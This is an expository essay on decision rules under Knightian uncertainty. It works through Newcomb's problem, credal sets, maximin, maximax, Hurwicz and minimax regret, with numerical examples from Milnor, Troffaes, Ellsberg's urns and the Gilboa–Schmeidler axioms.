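# Decision rules under Knightian uncertainty: worst-case and best-case choice when a predictor is involved

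## Choosing without probabilities, and choosing after being predicted

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose, given what they believe and want. The standard method is to list the ways things could go, assign a probability to each, and take the option that does best on average. This method is hard to apply in two kinds of situation. In one, the chooser has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. In the other, she is unsure what someone has predicted she will choose, and even if she has probabilities, it is hard to say which ones she should use to calculate the average.

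### Risk and uncertainty

A lack of usable probabilities goes by the name of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, took the bursting of champagne bottles as his tame case. Nobody can tell which bottle will burst, but a producer knows roughly what share of them will, so the breakages are a cost like labour or materials and the customer pays for them. Now suppose a manufacturer is thinking of enlarging his factory. He can do sums about it, and he will end up with some estimate of how the expansion will turn out. What he cannot do is look up how often such expansions succeed, because there are too few cases enough like his to count. Knight proposed the word "risk" for the measurable kind of uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. (The usage is not universal. Physicists, as Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty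 and Decision Making*, points out, speak of uncertainty when they do know the probabilities and of ambiguity when they don't.)

According to Knight, the manufacturer has an opinion and also a view of how far to trust it, which he may well express as a fraction. Knight objected that this fraction isn't based on a class of similar cases. He also allowed that the difference between risk and uncertainty is one of degree, since no two cases are wholly alike and none is wholly unlike the rest. Much depends on what the chooser assumes. Bradley observes that rolling the same dice is a matter of risk for someone who assumes they are fair, and of something less clear for someone who doesn't.

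Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term bounded uncertainty for cases between ordinary risk and a complete lack of information about probabilities. The chooser knows only that a probability lies within some range, say between 10 and 20 percent. A very narrow range puts her close to ordinary risk, while a range from 1 to 99 percent gives her practically no information.

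The old Principle of Insufficient Reason treats every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary, because a chooser with no reason to think the possibilities unequal has no reason to think them equal either. The probabilities also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A factory expansion has a one-half chance of success if the possible outcomes are success and failure, but a one-third chance if breaking even is listed as a third outcome. Knight himself granted that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would, if he had to bet, act as though the chances were equal, but betting this way would not mean he knew anything more about the urn.

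### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. The rows are acts the chooser can take, and the columns are states, the ways the world may be, exactly one of which is true. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the chooser wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $5 on heads and loses $3 on tails. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking the bet has an expected utility of ½ × 5 − ½ × 3 = 1 and refusing it has 0, so the bet is worth taking.

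Some choices can be made without probabilities. One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In another bet from the University of Notre Dame, a player must call heads or tails. If the coin lands heads, the player wins $5 for calling heads or $2 for calling tails. If it lands tails, the player loses $1 either way. Calling heads dominates calling tails, and would still do so if the coin were bent and nobody knew how. This is why dominance looks so attractive to someone under Knightian uncertainty.

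Dominance reasoning can mislead badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. But studying makes passing more likely, and his decision table treats the result as if studying had no bearing on it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in an adequate table to be independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean either that the act has no causal influence on the state or that the act is no evidence about the state. The student's table fails both conditions, so it is inadequate on either meaning.

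### Sets of probabilities

A chooser who can't settle on one probability distribution can keep all the distributions she regards as admissible. Together they form a set of probabilities, or *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens this set to a committee. Each member has a definite opinion about everything, and the committee's opinions together represent the chooser's state of mind. She puts no weights on the members. If she did, she could average their opinions into a single distribution and use ordinary expected utility.

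An act now has a range of expected utilities, one for each member of the set. Write P for the set, p(s) for the probability that a member p gives to state s, and u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Then:

- lowest expected utility of a = the minimum, over all p in P, of Σ p(s) × u(a, s)
- highest expected utility of a = the maximum, over all p in P, of the same sum

Suppose a bet gains 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and loses 5 units if it lands tails, and the chooser knows only that the chance of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet's expected utility is 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5, which rises from −0.5 at p = 0.3 to 5.5 at p = 0.7. Refusing has an expected utility of 0 whatever p is. Someone who maximizes expected utility would therefore refuse if they put p below one third and accept if they put it above. A chooser who judges acts by their lowest expected utility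 refuses, because −0.5 is less than 0, and one who judges them by their highest accepts, because 5.5 is greater than 0.

The range leaves out how a bet's value varies with the chance of heads, which matters when bets are combined. Suppose the same chooser can also take the mirror-image bet, which pays 10 on tails and costs 5 on heads. Its range is also −0.5 to 5.5, but anyone who takes both bets wins 10 on one and loses 5 on the other, for a certain gain of 5. Adding the two lowest values would give −1, which is wrong because the chance of heads that is worst for one bet is best for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a similar pair of bets as a puzzle for people who represent uncertainty with sets of probabilities, since refusing either bet seems reasonable when it is considered alone, but refusing both gives up a certain gain. The safe procedure is to calculate the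 value of a whole plan under each admissible distribution, and only then find the lowest and highest values.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he owed to a physicist, William Newcomb. A chooser faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast which she will do. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put a large prize in the opaque box; if it was two-boxing, the predictor left that box empty. The transparent box holds a small prize in any case. The usual sums are a million dollars and a thousand dollars, but 10 and 1 make for easier arithmetic:

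| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Take two boxes** | 11 | 1 |

When the forecast is right, the chooser gets 10 for one-boxing or 1 for two-boxing. The other two payoffs, 0 and 11, result from *mispredictions*, in which she does something other than what the predictor forecast.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) specifies the details of the problem, which matter more than they seem to. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the chooser starts deliberating, and nobody alters them afterwards. She then has ample time to think and may change her mind, which rules out versions where she thinks early enough to influence the prediction. She plays once and cares only about her own winnings. She knows, on good evidence, that the predictor is right with some probability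 R, which is the same for people who take one box as for people who take two.

The case for taking one box rests on expected payoff. If she takes one box, the prize is there with probability R, so she can expect 10R. If she takes both, she can expect 1 × R + 11 × (1 − R), or 11 − 10R. With R at 0.9, she can expect 9 from one box and 2 from both. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R is above 0.55, or above 0.5005 with the usual dollar amounts. The predictor then needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss, which is part of why Neal thinks someone could stage the problem today.

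The case for taking both boxes is dominance. The opaque box is already full or empty, and her choice can't change that. If it is full, taking both boxes gets her 11 instead of 10, and if it is empty, 1 instead of 0. Two-boxing is still better if she assigns a probability to the forecast, as long as that probability is the same for both acts. If q is the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, one-boxing is worth 10q and two-boxing is worth 10q + 1.

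Each sum comes from a different theory. Under *evidential decision theory*, the chooser weighs each outcome by the probability of the state given the act, so the act counts as evidence about the state. Under *causal decision theory*, she lets the act change the probability of a state only to the extent that the act would causally influence that state. The theories give the same answer for the student and his exam, because studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. They can differ in Newcomb's problem, where the act is evidence about the state but does not influence it.

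Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show that the choice of columns can change which act looks best. If the columns are relabelled "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", one-boxing yields 10 and 0 respectively, and two-boxing yields 1 and 11. Neither act dominates any more, and if the forecast is 90 percent likely to be right, one-boxing looks obvious. Which table is the proper one depends on which kind of independence the states should have, and the two camps disagree about that.

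Two-boxers support their view with cases like one of Nozick's, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe's father was either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease came with a genetic inclination toward academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but he notices that becoming an athlete would be evidence that he is Tom's son. It would be absurd to give up the academic career for that reason, since nothing he does now will change who his father was, and two-boxers think one-boxing is the same mistake.

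One-boxers answer that they leave with more money. A source from the University of Notre Dame adds that a bystander with the same evidence as the chooser would sensibly bet that she will do better if she takes one box, so it is hard to see how taking two could be rational. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. Many of them grant that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the predictor arrives, but they say that once the boxes are full or empty, taking both gets the chooser an extra unit.

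Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, from a large poll of professional philosophers, reports that 31 percent accepted or leaned towards one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, reports 39 percent for two boxes. Among the 48 decision theorists in the breakdown, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one, which is a large lead but in a small group.

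### Acts and policies

So far the chooser has picked an act, one thing to do on one occasion. A *policy* names an act for every observation she might make before choosing. For example, a buyer who will hear a price, high or low, and then buy or refuse has two acts and four policies: always buy, never buy, buy only at the low price, or buy only at the high price.

The difference between choosing a policy and choosing an act matters when someone else can anticipate the plan. A seller who knows that a buyer would refuse the high price offers her the low one, and she buys. The next customer would buy at any price, so the seller charges him the high price, and he buys too. Both customers bought, but the first paid less because she would have refused the high price, even though she was never offered it. In Newcomb's problem as stated, the chooser learns nothing about the forecast before she decides,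 so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

The same distinction arises in research on learning programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with infra-Bayesianism, a theory that joins sets of probabilities to worst-case choice. Reinforcement learning usually assumes surroundings that react only to what the program actually does. Aryal and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when other parties form expectations about the program, as human drivers do about a self-driving car's driving style.

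### A forecast with no probability

In the table for Newcomb's problem, the state of the world is the forecast. Neal's chooser knows how good the predictor is. A chooser who knows neither the predictor's track record nor its method is in much the same position as Knight's manufacturer, because she has no single probability for the forecast. She may also be unsure whether the forecast is independent of her choice. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no causal effect on the contents, but they say that a chooser who cannot rule out such an effect has reason to take only one.

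A set of probabilities can express either kind of doubt, but the chooser has to decide what they are probabilities of. Suppose her range is 0.3 to 0.7. If this is the chance q that the predictor forecast one-boxing, regardless of what she then does, one-boxing is worth between 3 and 7 and two-boxing between 4 and 8, and two-boxing is ahead by 1 at every value of q. If it is instead the predictor's accuracy R, the two ranges of value are the same, but two-boxing is ahead by 5 when R is 0.3 and behind by 3 when R is 0.7. If the accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest expected value of one-boxing, 6, is greater than the highest expected value of two-boxing, 5. A chooser without a single probability for the forecast therefore has to decide which probabilities to admit and whether they may change with what she chooses.

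## Working out what each rule recommends

The best-known rules for choosing without probabilities turn each act's payoffs into a single score and recommend the act with the best score. They can disagree completely. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the mathematical properties of several such rules, and a small table of his shows how far apart they can be:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
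|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **a3** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **a4** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are utilities, and the chooser has no idea which state is true. No act dominates another, so dominance can't settle the matter.

### Five rules on one table

With u(a, s) again standing for the utility of act a in state s, the rules score an act like this:

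- equal weights: the average of u(a, s) over all states; the highest score wins
- maximin: the minimum of u(a, s) over all states; the highest score wins
- maximax: the maximum of u(a, s) over all states; the highest score wins
- Hurwicz: t × the minimum + (1 − t) × the maximum; the highest score wins
- minimax regret: the maximum, over all states, of the best payoff available in s minus u(a, s); the lowest score wins

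Equal weights applies the Principle of Insufficient Reason, which *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) traces to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. The payoffs of a1 add up to 5 and average 1.25, while those of every other act add up to 4 and average 1, so equal weights recommends a1.

John von Neumann used maximin for games against an intelligent opponent. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to problems where the unknown state of the world takes the opponent's place. The worst payoffs of the four acts are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so maximin recommends a2. The best payoffs are 2, 1, 4 and 3, so maximax recommends a3.

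The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of maximin and maximax in a three-page note of February 1951. According to the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he cared less about this formula than about the class of rules that use only an act's best and worst cases. The formula gives weight t to the worst case and 1 − t to the best. In Milnor's table, a2 scores 1 whatever t is, because its best and worst cases are the same. The other acts have a worst case of 0, so a1 scores 2(1 − t), a3 scores 4(1 − t) and a4 scores 3(1 − t). Of these, a3 scores highest for any t below 1, and it overtakes a2 when the weight on the best case passes 1/4.

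A chooser can find her t by asking what guaranteed payoff would be as good to her as an act with a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1. If her answer is 0.4, she puts a weight of 0.4 on the best case, so t is 0.6.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, found maximin "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts, and in 1951 he suggested looking at regret. Despite the name, regret here is no feeling. It is the amount by which an act falls short of the best act for the state that turns out to be true. The best payoffs in the four columns are 2, 4, 1 and 1, and subtracting each act's payoffs from these gives the regret table:

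| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **a2** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **a3** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **a4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret recommends a4. This act isn't the best in any state, but it is never more than 1 short of the best.

### Worst and best expected utility

A chooser who can narrow down the probabilities of the states, but not to a single distribution, can apply the same rules to each act's expected utilities under the remaining distributions. The worst-case rule then recommends the act whose lowest expected utility is highest, and the best-case rule recommends the act whose highest expected utility is highest. These versions are often called Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax. The Hurwicz rule scores each act by adding t times its lowest expected utility to (1 − t) times its highest. The rules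 for bare states are the special case in which the chooser admits every possible distribution. One of those distributions makes the act's worst state certain, so the act's lowest expected utility is its lowest payoff.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applies the rules to a coin whose chance of heads, p, is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. He assumes that the coin is independent of what the chooser does, so the same range applies to every act. Five of his six acts are enough here. An act's expected utility changes at a constant rate as p rises, which means that its lowest and highest values are at the two ends of the range:

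| | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| **b2** | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| **b3** | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| **b4** | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| **b5** | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The worst-case rule recommends b5, the safe act, and the best-case rule recommends b2, which pays only on tails. The Hurwicz rule can also recommend b3. It scores b2 at 2.88 − 1.68t, b3 at 2.70 − 0.42t, and b5 at 2.35, so it recommends b2 if t is below 1/7, b3 if t is between 1/7 and 5/6, and b5 if t is above 5/6.

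Much of this disagreement comes from how wide the range is. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a medical example of how a range can narrow. The records of three clinicians, each taken alone, put a patient's chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrower range depends on that extra assumption, and under the economist Charles Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

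Suppose that evidence of this kind narrowed the coin's chance of heads to between 0.5 and 0.6. The expected utility of b3 would then lie between 2.5 and 2.6. The highest expected utility of any other act would be 2.4, for b1 at p = 0.6. The worst-case rule, the best-case rule and every mixture of them would therefore recommend b3. If the chooser narrowed the range to a single value of p, each act's lowest and highest expected utilities would be equal, so t would not affect any score. All these rules would then amount to maximizing expected utility.

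### Rules that only exclude acts

A chooser who doubts that a range of probabilities always justifies one recommendation can use a rule that only eliminates indefensible acts. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi advocated, keeps an act if it has the highest expected utility under at least one admissible distribution. *Maximality*, which comes from the statistician Peter Walley, is more lenient because it eliminates an act only if some other single act has a higher expected utility under every admissible distribution.

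With the original range of 0.28 to 0.70, b2 is best when p is below 0.4, b3 when p is between 0.4 and two thirds, and b1 when p is above two thirds. These three acts are E-admissible. Maximality rules out b4 because b4 is never worth more than 2.30, while b5 is always worth 2.35. It doesn't rule out b5, because no single act is better than b5 at every value of p. Some act is always better, though, since b2 is better than b5 when p is below about 0.41 and b3 is better when p is above 0.35.

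This is awkward for the worst-case rule, which recommends b5 even though b5 is not the best option under any probability in the set. A defender of the rule can answer that the chooser wanted a guarantee of 2.35, not the best option under some particular probability.

Maximality also handles the pair of mirror-image bets on a coin sensibly, where taking both yields a certain gain of 5. It permits refusing either bet if it is the only one offered, but it excludes a plan to refuse both, because taking both is better under every distribution.

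Troffaes points out that shrinking the set of probabilities never adds an act to those that maximality or E-admissibility permits. The worst-case and best-case rules usually recommend a single act even when the chooser knows nothing, but shrinking the set can change which act they recommend, as with b5 and b3. Bradley suspects that ruling acts out may be all that rationality can do under severe uncertainty. But the chooser still has to pick an act, and in the coin example E-admissibility permits her to stake everything on either heads or tails.

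### Conditions that separate the rules

Another way to compare the rules is to write down conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet, and see which rules meet them. Milnor's list starts with conditions that equal weights, maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret all satisfy. Each rule gives a complete and consistent ranking of the acts on offer, for instance, and the ranking doesn't depend on how anyone labels the acts or the states. An act that is better in every state always ranks higher. The rules part ways over four other conditions:

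| | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz (t below 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding an act doesn't change the ranking of the others** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Adding the same bonus to every act in one state changes nothing** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing** | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **A coin toss between two tied acts is no worse than either** | yes | yes | no | yes |

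Maximax is the Hurwicz rule with t = 0, so it belongs in the same column. Milnor proved that the conditions in each column, together with the shared ones, are satisfied by only one rule, or in Hurwicz's case by only one family of rules. Choosing between rules therefore means choosing which condition to give up.

We can test the bonus condition on Milnor's table by adding 2 to every act's payoff in states 3 and 4. Although the chooser gets this bonus whatever she does, it changes maximin's recommendation from a2 to a1, because the worst case of a1 rises from 0 to 2 while the worst case of a2 stays at 1. The regret table doesn't change, because the bonus raises the best payoff in a column by as much as it raises the others.

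The coin-toss condition counts against optimism. Suppose one act has utilities 4, 0 and 0 in three states, and another has 0, 4 and 0. Each act scores 4 under maximax. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected utility of 2 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3, so it scores 2, even though the toss always selects an act that scores 4.

Milnor's proofs also assume that the same payoffs can occur in different states. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that will face either a recession or a boom, where even the worst payoff in a boom is better than any payoff in a recession. One act pays 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin recommends the second, giving up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession. Milnor's conditions for maximin no longer require this choice. A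 rule that compares acts only by their payoffs in a boom also satisfies them, because the condition about labels works by swapping payoffs between states, and here no payoff can occur in both. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is again the only possible rule if the ranges of payoffs overlap and one adds a condition on mixing acts with a constant payoff. The axioms therefore support maximin least where some states are bad whatever one does.

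### Regret and the added act

Minimax regret fails the condition about adding acts. Suppose we add to Milnor's table an act a5 that pays 0, 0, 0 and 3. The best payoff in state 4 rises from 1 to 3, so every other act's regret in that state goes up by 2. The largest regrets are now 2 for a1, 3 for a2, a3 and a4, and 4 for a5. The rule recommended a4 before and now recommends a1, which can look strange because the new act has the highest maximum regret of the five.

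The statistician Herman Chernoff thought this a very serious objection. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that an undominated act generally exists among those that minimize the largest regret, so a chooser following the rule need not take a plainly inferior act. In the example, neither a1 nor a4 is dominated, with or without a5. The reply shows that the switch does no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that a5 is relevant to the choice between a1 and a4. To think it relevant, one has to accept that acts should be judged by how far they fall short of what was possible, since a new possibility changes those shortfalls.

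Comparing acts two at a time keeps a third act from interfering, but *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that such comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose that across three states, act x yields 3, 1, 0; y yields 0, 3, 1; and z yields 1, 0, 3. Between x and y, the largest regret is 2 for x and 3 for y, so x wins. By the same margin, y beats z and z beats x, so a chooser who compared pairs would never finish. More recently, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the dependence on what else is available by describing what the chooser picks from each whole menu of acts instead of how she ranks pairs.

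### Equal weights and the divided state

Under equal weights, the probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities, as with the factory expansion, so the recommended act can depend on this too. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows this with an investor who splits an economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. Splitting state 2 of Milnor's table in the same way gives five states, two of which have the old state 2's payoffs. The average is then 1.6 for a3, 1.4 for a1 and a4, and 1 for a2, so equal weights recommends a3 instead of a1. If the chooser then learned that there is no life on Mars, she would drop one of the two columns and go back to a1.

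Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow made immunity to such splitting one of four axioms. The others are that labels make no difference, that an act is never ranked below one it dominates, and that if a menu is shortened and some of its best acts remain, those are exactly the best acts on the shorter menu. Given some technical assumptions, Arrow and Hurwicz proved that any rule satisfying all four depends only on each act's worst and best payoffs. This rules out equal weights and minimax regret, and Denœux regards the result as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. But the result doesn't determine the exact formula, since the weight on the worst case could, for example, vary with the gap between worst and best.

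### The payoffs in between

It is surprising that such mild conditions should make every middling payoff irrelevant. The essay on Hurwicz's rule gives a simplified proof, which works as follows with payoffs of 0 and 4:

1. Compare an act that pays 0, 4, 4 in three states with one that pays 4, 0, 0. Each has the same payoff in state 2 as in state 3, so merging those states changes nothing. This leaves 0, 4 against 4, 0.
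2. These differ only in which state has which label, so they tie. The original acts therefore tie as well.
3. Relabelling the states turns 4, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 4. So 0, 4, 4 ties with 0, 0, 4.
4. An act that pays 0, x, 4, with x anywhere from 0 to 4, is at least as good as 0, 0, 4 and no better than 0, 4, 4. Since those two tie, it ties with both.

The third step is hard to accept. The act that yields 0, 4, 4 is better than the one that yields 0, 0, 4 in state 2 and equal to it in the other states, so it dominates. But maximin, maximax and every mixture of them give the two acts the same score. These rules avoid contradiction only because the dominance condition they satisfy is weak. It ranks one act above another only if the first is better in every state.

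A chooser could strike out dominated acts before applying the rule, but the ranking would then depend on which acts are available, which was the complaint against minimax regret. If the only acts available are (0, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 0), they tie. Adding (0, 4, 4) eliminates (0, 0, 4) but not (4, 0, 0). Another repair, called leximin, breaks ties between worst payoffs by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. Under leximin (0, 4, 4) beats (4, 0, 0), but they tie if states 2 and 3 are merged, so the ranking again depends on how one divides the states.

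Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy the stronger dominance condition, rank acts consistently, treat two states alike when neither is more probable, keep its ranking when acts are added, and be unaffected by splitting states. He concludes that the standard objection to equal weights is too strong, because it would also rule out every plausible rival. One solution would be a non-arbitrary principle for dividing states. He considers counting two states as different only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably make the number of states enormous.

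The theorem gives reason to doubt all the rules, but they aren't equally sensitive to splitting states. Splitting a state can change leximin's choice between two acts only if they have the same worst payoff. If every state gets equal weight, splitting state 2 of Milnor's table enough times brings each act's average payoff arbitrarily close to its payoff in that state.

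## Choosing between pessimism and optimism

A chooser can use Milnor's conditions to see what she gives up with each rule, but not to decide whether to look at the worst case or the best. The usual argument for pessimism starts with bets on draws from urns, where many people choose in a way that no single probability distribution can explain.

### Ellsberg's urns

Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the chooser doesn't know how many of each. She can bet on either colour from either urn, and she wins $100 if she draws that colour. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that people tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A to urn B.

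Someone who would rather bet on red from A than on red from B seems to think that fewer than half the balls in B are red. If she would also rather bet on black from A, she seems to think that fewer than half are black, and these can't both be true. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain her choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so it makes no difference how steeply her utility rises with money.

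The worst-case rule explains why she prefers to bet on urn A. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and she thinks the chance of red in urn B could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, then each bet on B has a lowest expected utility of 0.3, while each bet on A has an expected utility of 0.5. This explanation needs the set of probabilities, because maximin over states alone can't distinguish between bets that all have a worst payoff of 0.

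A second example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of winning depends on the colours she bets on:

| Winning colours | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Black** | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Red or yellow** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Black or yellow** | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. This reversal is odd because making yellow a winning colour improves both bets equally. It violates Savage's theory of expected utility, though Savage himself broke its axioms when Ellsberg tested him.

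The worst-case rule yields both majority preferences, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. The best-case rule yields the opposite preferences, which a minority of people have. Under the Hurwicz rule, black scores (1 − t) × 2/3 and red or yellow scores 1 − 2t/3. This rule yields the majority preferences when t is above 1/2 and the minority preferences when t is below 1/2.

So the urn choices are evidence of some pessimism, but people could make them while still giving the best case some weight. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, says that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't actually expect the worst.

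### The value of hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, derived the worst-case rule from conditions on a chooser's preferences. In their setting an act gives her a lottery with known odds in each state, and a constant act gives her the same lottery in every state. She can also mix two acts by letting a coin, fair or biased, decide between them. The conditions are:

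- She can rank all the acts, and her ranking is consistent.
- If she prefers one act to another, she still does after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same constant act.
- If she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, she ranks it at least as high.
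- If two acts tie, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a chooser meets all five conditions exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility, given some utility function and some set of probabilities. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine the set uniquely, provided that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members.

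The pessimism comes from the condition about tied acts. Suppose the chooser tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B. Her chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains. This hedge makes the mixture worth 0.5 to her, although each bet alone is worth 0.3. Expected utility theory rules this out because it extends the second condition to mixtures with any act, constant or not. A toss between two tied bets must then tie with both. Gilboa and Schmeidler limit the condition to constant acts, which pay the same in every state and so can't offset an act's bad states.

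The proof assigns each act the utility of a constant act that the chooser finds equally good. The conditions imply that an even mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their separate values. This makes the value function dome-shaped, so a flat surface can touch it from above at every point. Each flat surface corresponds to a probability distribution, and the value of an act is the lowest value these distributions give it.

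The set in the theorem comes from the chooser's preferences, so it need not contain every distribution that her evidence allows. Suppose she knows nothing about urn B but values a bet on either colour at 0.4. According to the theorem, she is a worst-case chooser whose probabilities for each colour range from 0.4 to 0.6. She could equally be a Hurwicz chooser with the full range from 0 to 1 and a t of 0.6, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 is also 0.4. With only two states, moderate pessimism about a wide range always gives the same values as complete pessimism about a narrower one. The worst-case rule is therefore less extreme than its name suggests, at least when the chooser is free to pick the set.

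Guarino and Ziegler (2021) point out in *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance* that reversing Milnor's condition on mixtures turns his derivation of maximin into one of maximax, so optimists can have axioms too. A best-case chooser whose probability of drawing red from urn B ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 values bets on red and on black at 0.7 each, but a coin toss between them at only 0.5. Optimists and pessimists then disagree about whether hedging is attractive. The pessimist's view is more natural here, because it is hard to see why someone who doesn't mind which colour she bets on should object to letting a coin decide.

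The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used mixtures against the pessimist as well. With the 90-ball urn, consider two plans that both start with the toss of a fair coin:

- plan 1: bet on red after heads, and on black or yellow after tails
- plan 2: bet on black after heads, and on red or yellow after tails

Someone with the majority's preferences prefers plan 1's bet whichever way the coin lands. But each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin for each colour of ball, so both give an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Raiffa concluded that the preferences needed correcting.

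The worst-case rule does value the two plans equally, at 1/2. Under this rule, she can prefer each part of plan 1 without preferring the whole plan. She can lose money as a result if she starts with plan 2 and waits for the coin. After heads she would pay a small fee to switch from black to red, and after tails she would pay to switch from red or yellow to black or yellow. Either way, she has paid for the even chance she already had. She can avoid the fee by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, but then she must sometimes keep a bet that she would by then prefer to exchange.

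### What the floor guarantees

The simplest argument for the worst-case rule is that it guarantees a floor. If an act's lowest expected utility is 5, the chooser can expect at least 5 whichever admissible distribution is correct, and no other act offers a higher guarantee. This is a guarantee about an average, however, and the actual result can be far below it. Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, makes this the basis of an objection. A chooser faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

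| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drawer A** | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) |
| **Drawer B** | win $2 | win $10 |

If she has no probability for the box and counts each dollar as one unit of utility, drawer A's lowest expected utility is 3 and drawer B's is 2. The worst-case rule therefore recommends drawer A, which will almost certainly lose her $1,000, even though drawer B guarantees a gain. Soares concludes that the rule doesn't make anyone cautious in the ordinary sense. Someone who follows it prepares for the worst only where she has no probabilities, and elsewhere takes even large risks if they raise her expected utility.

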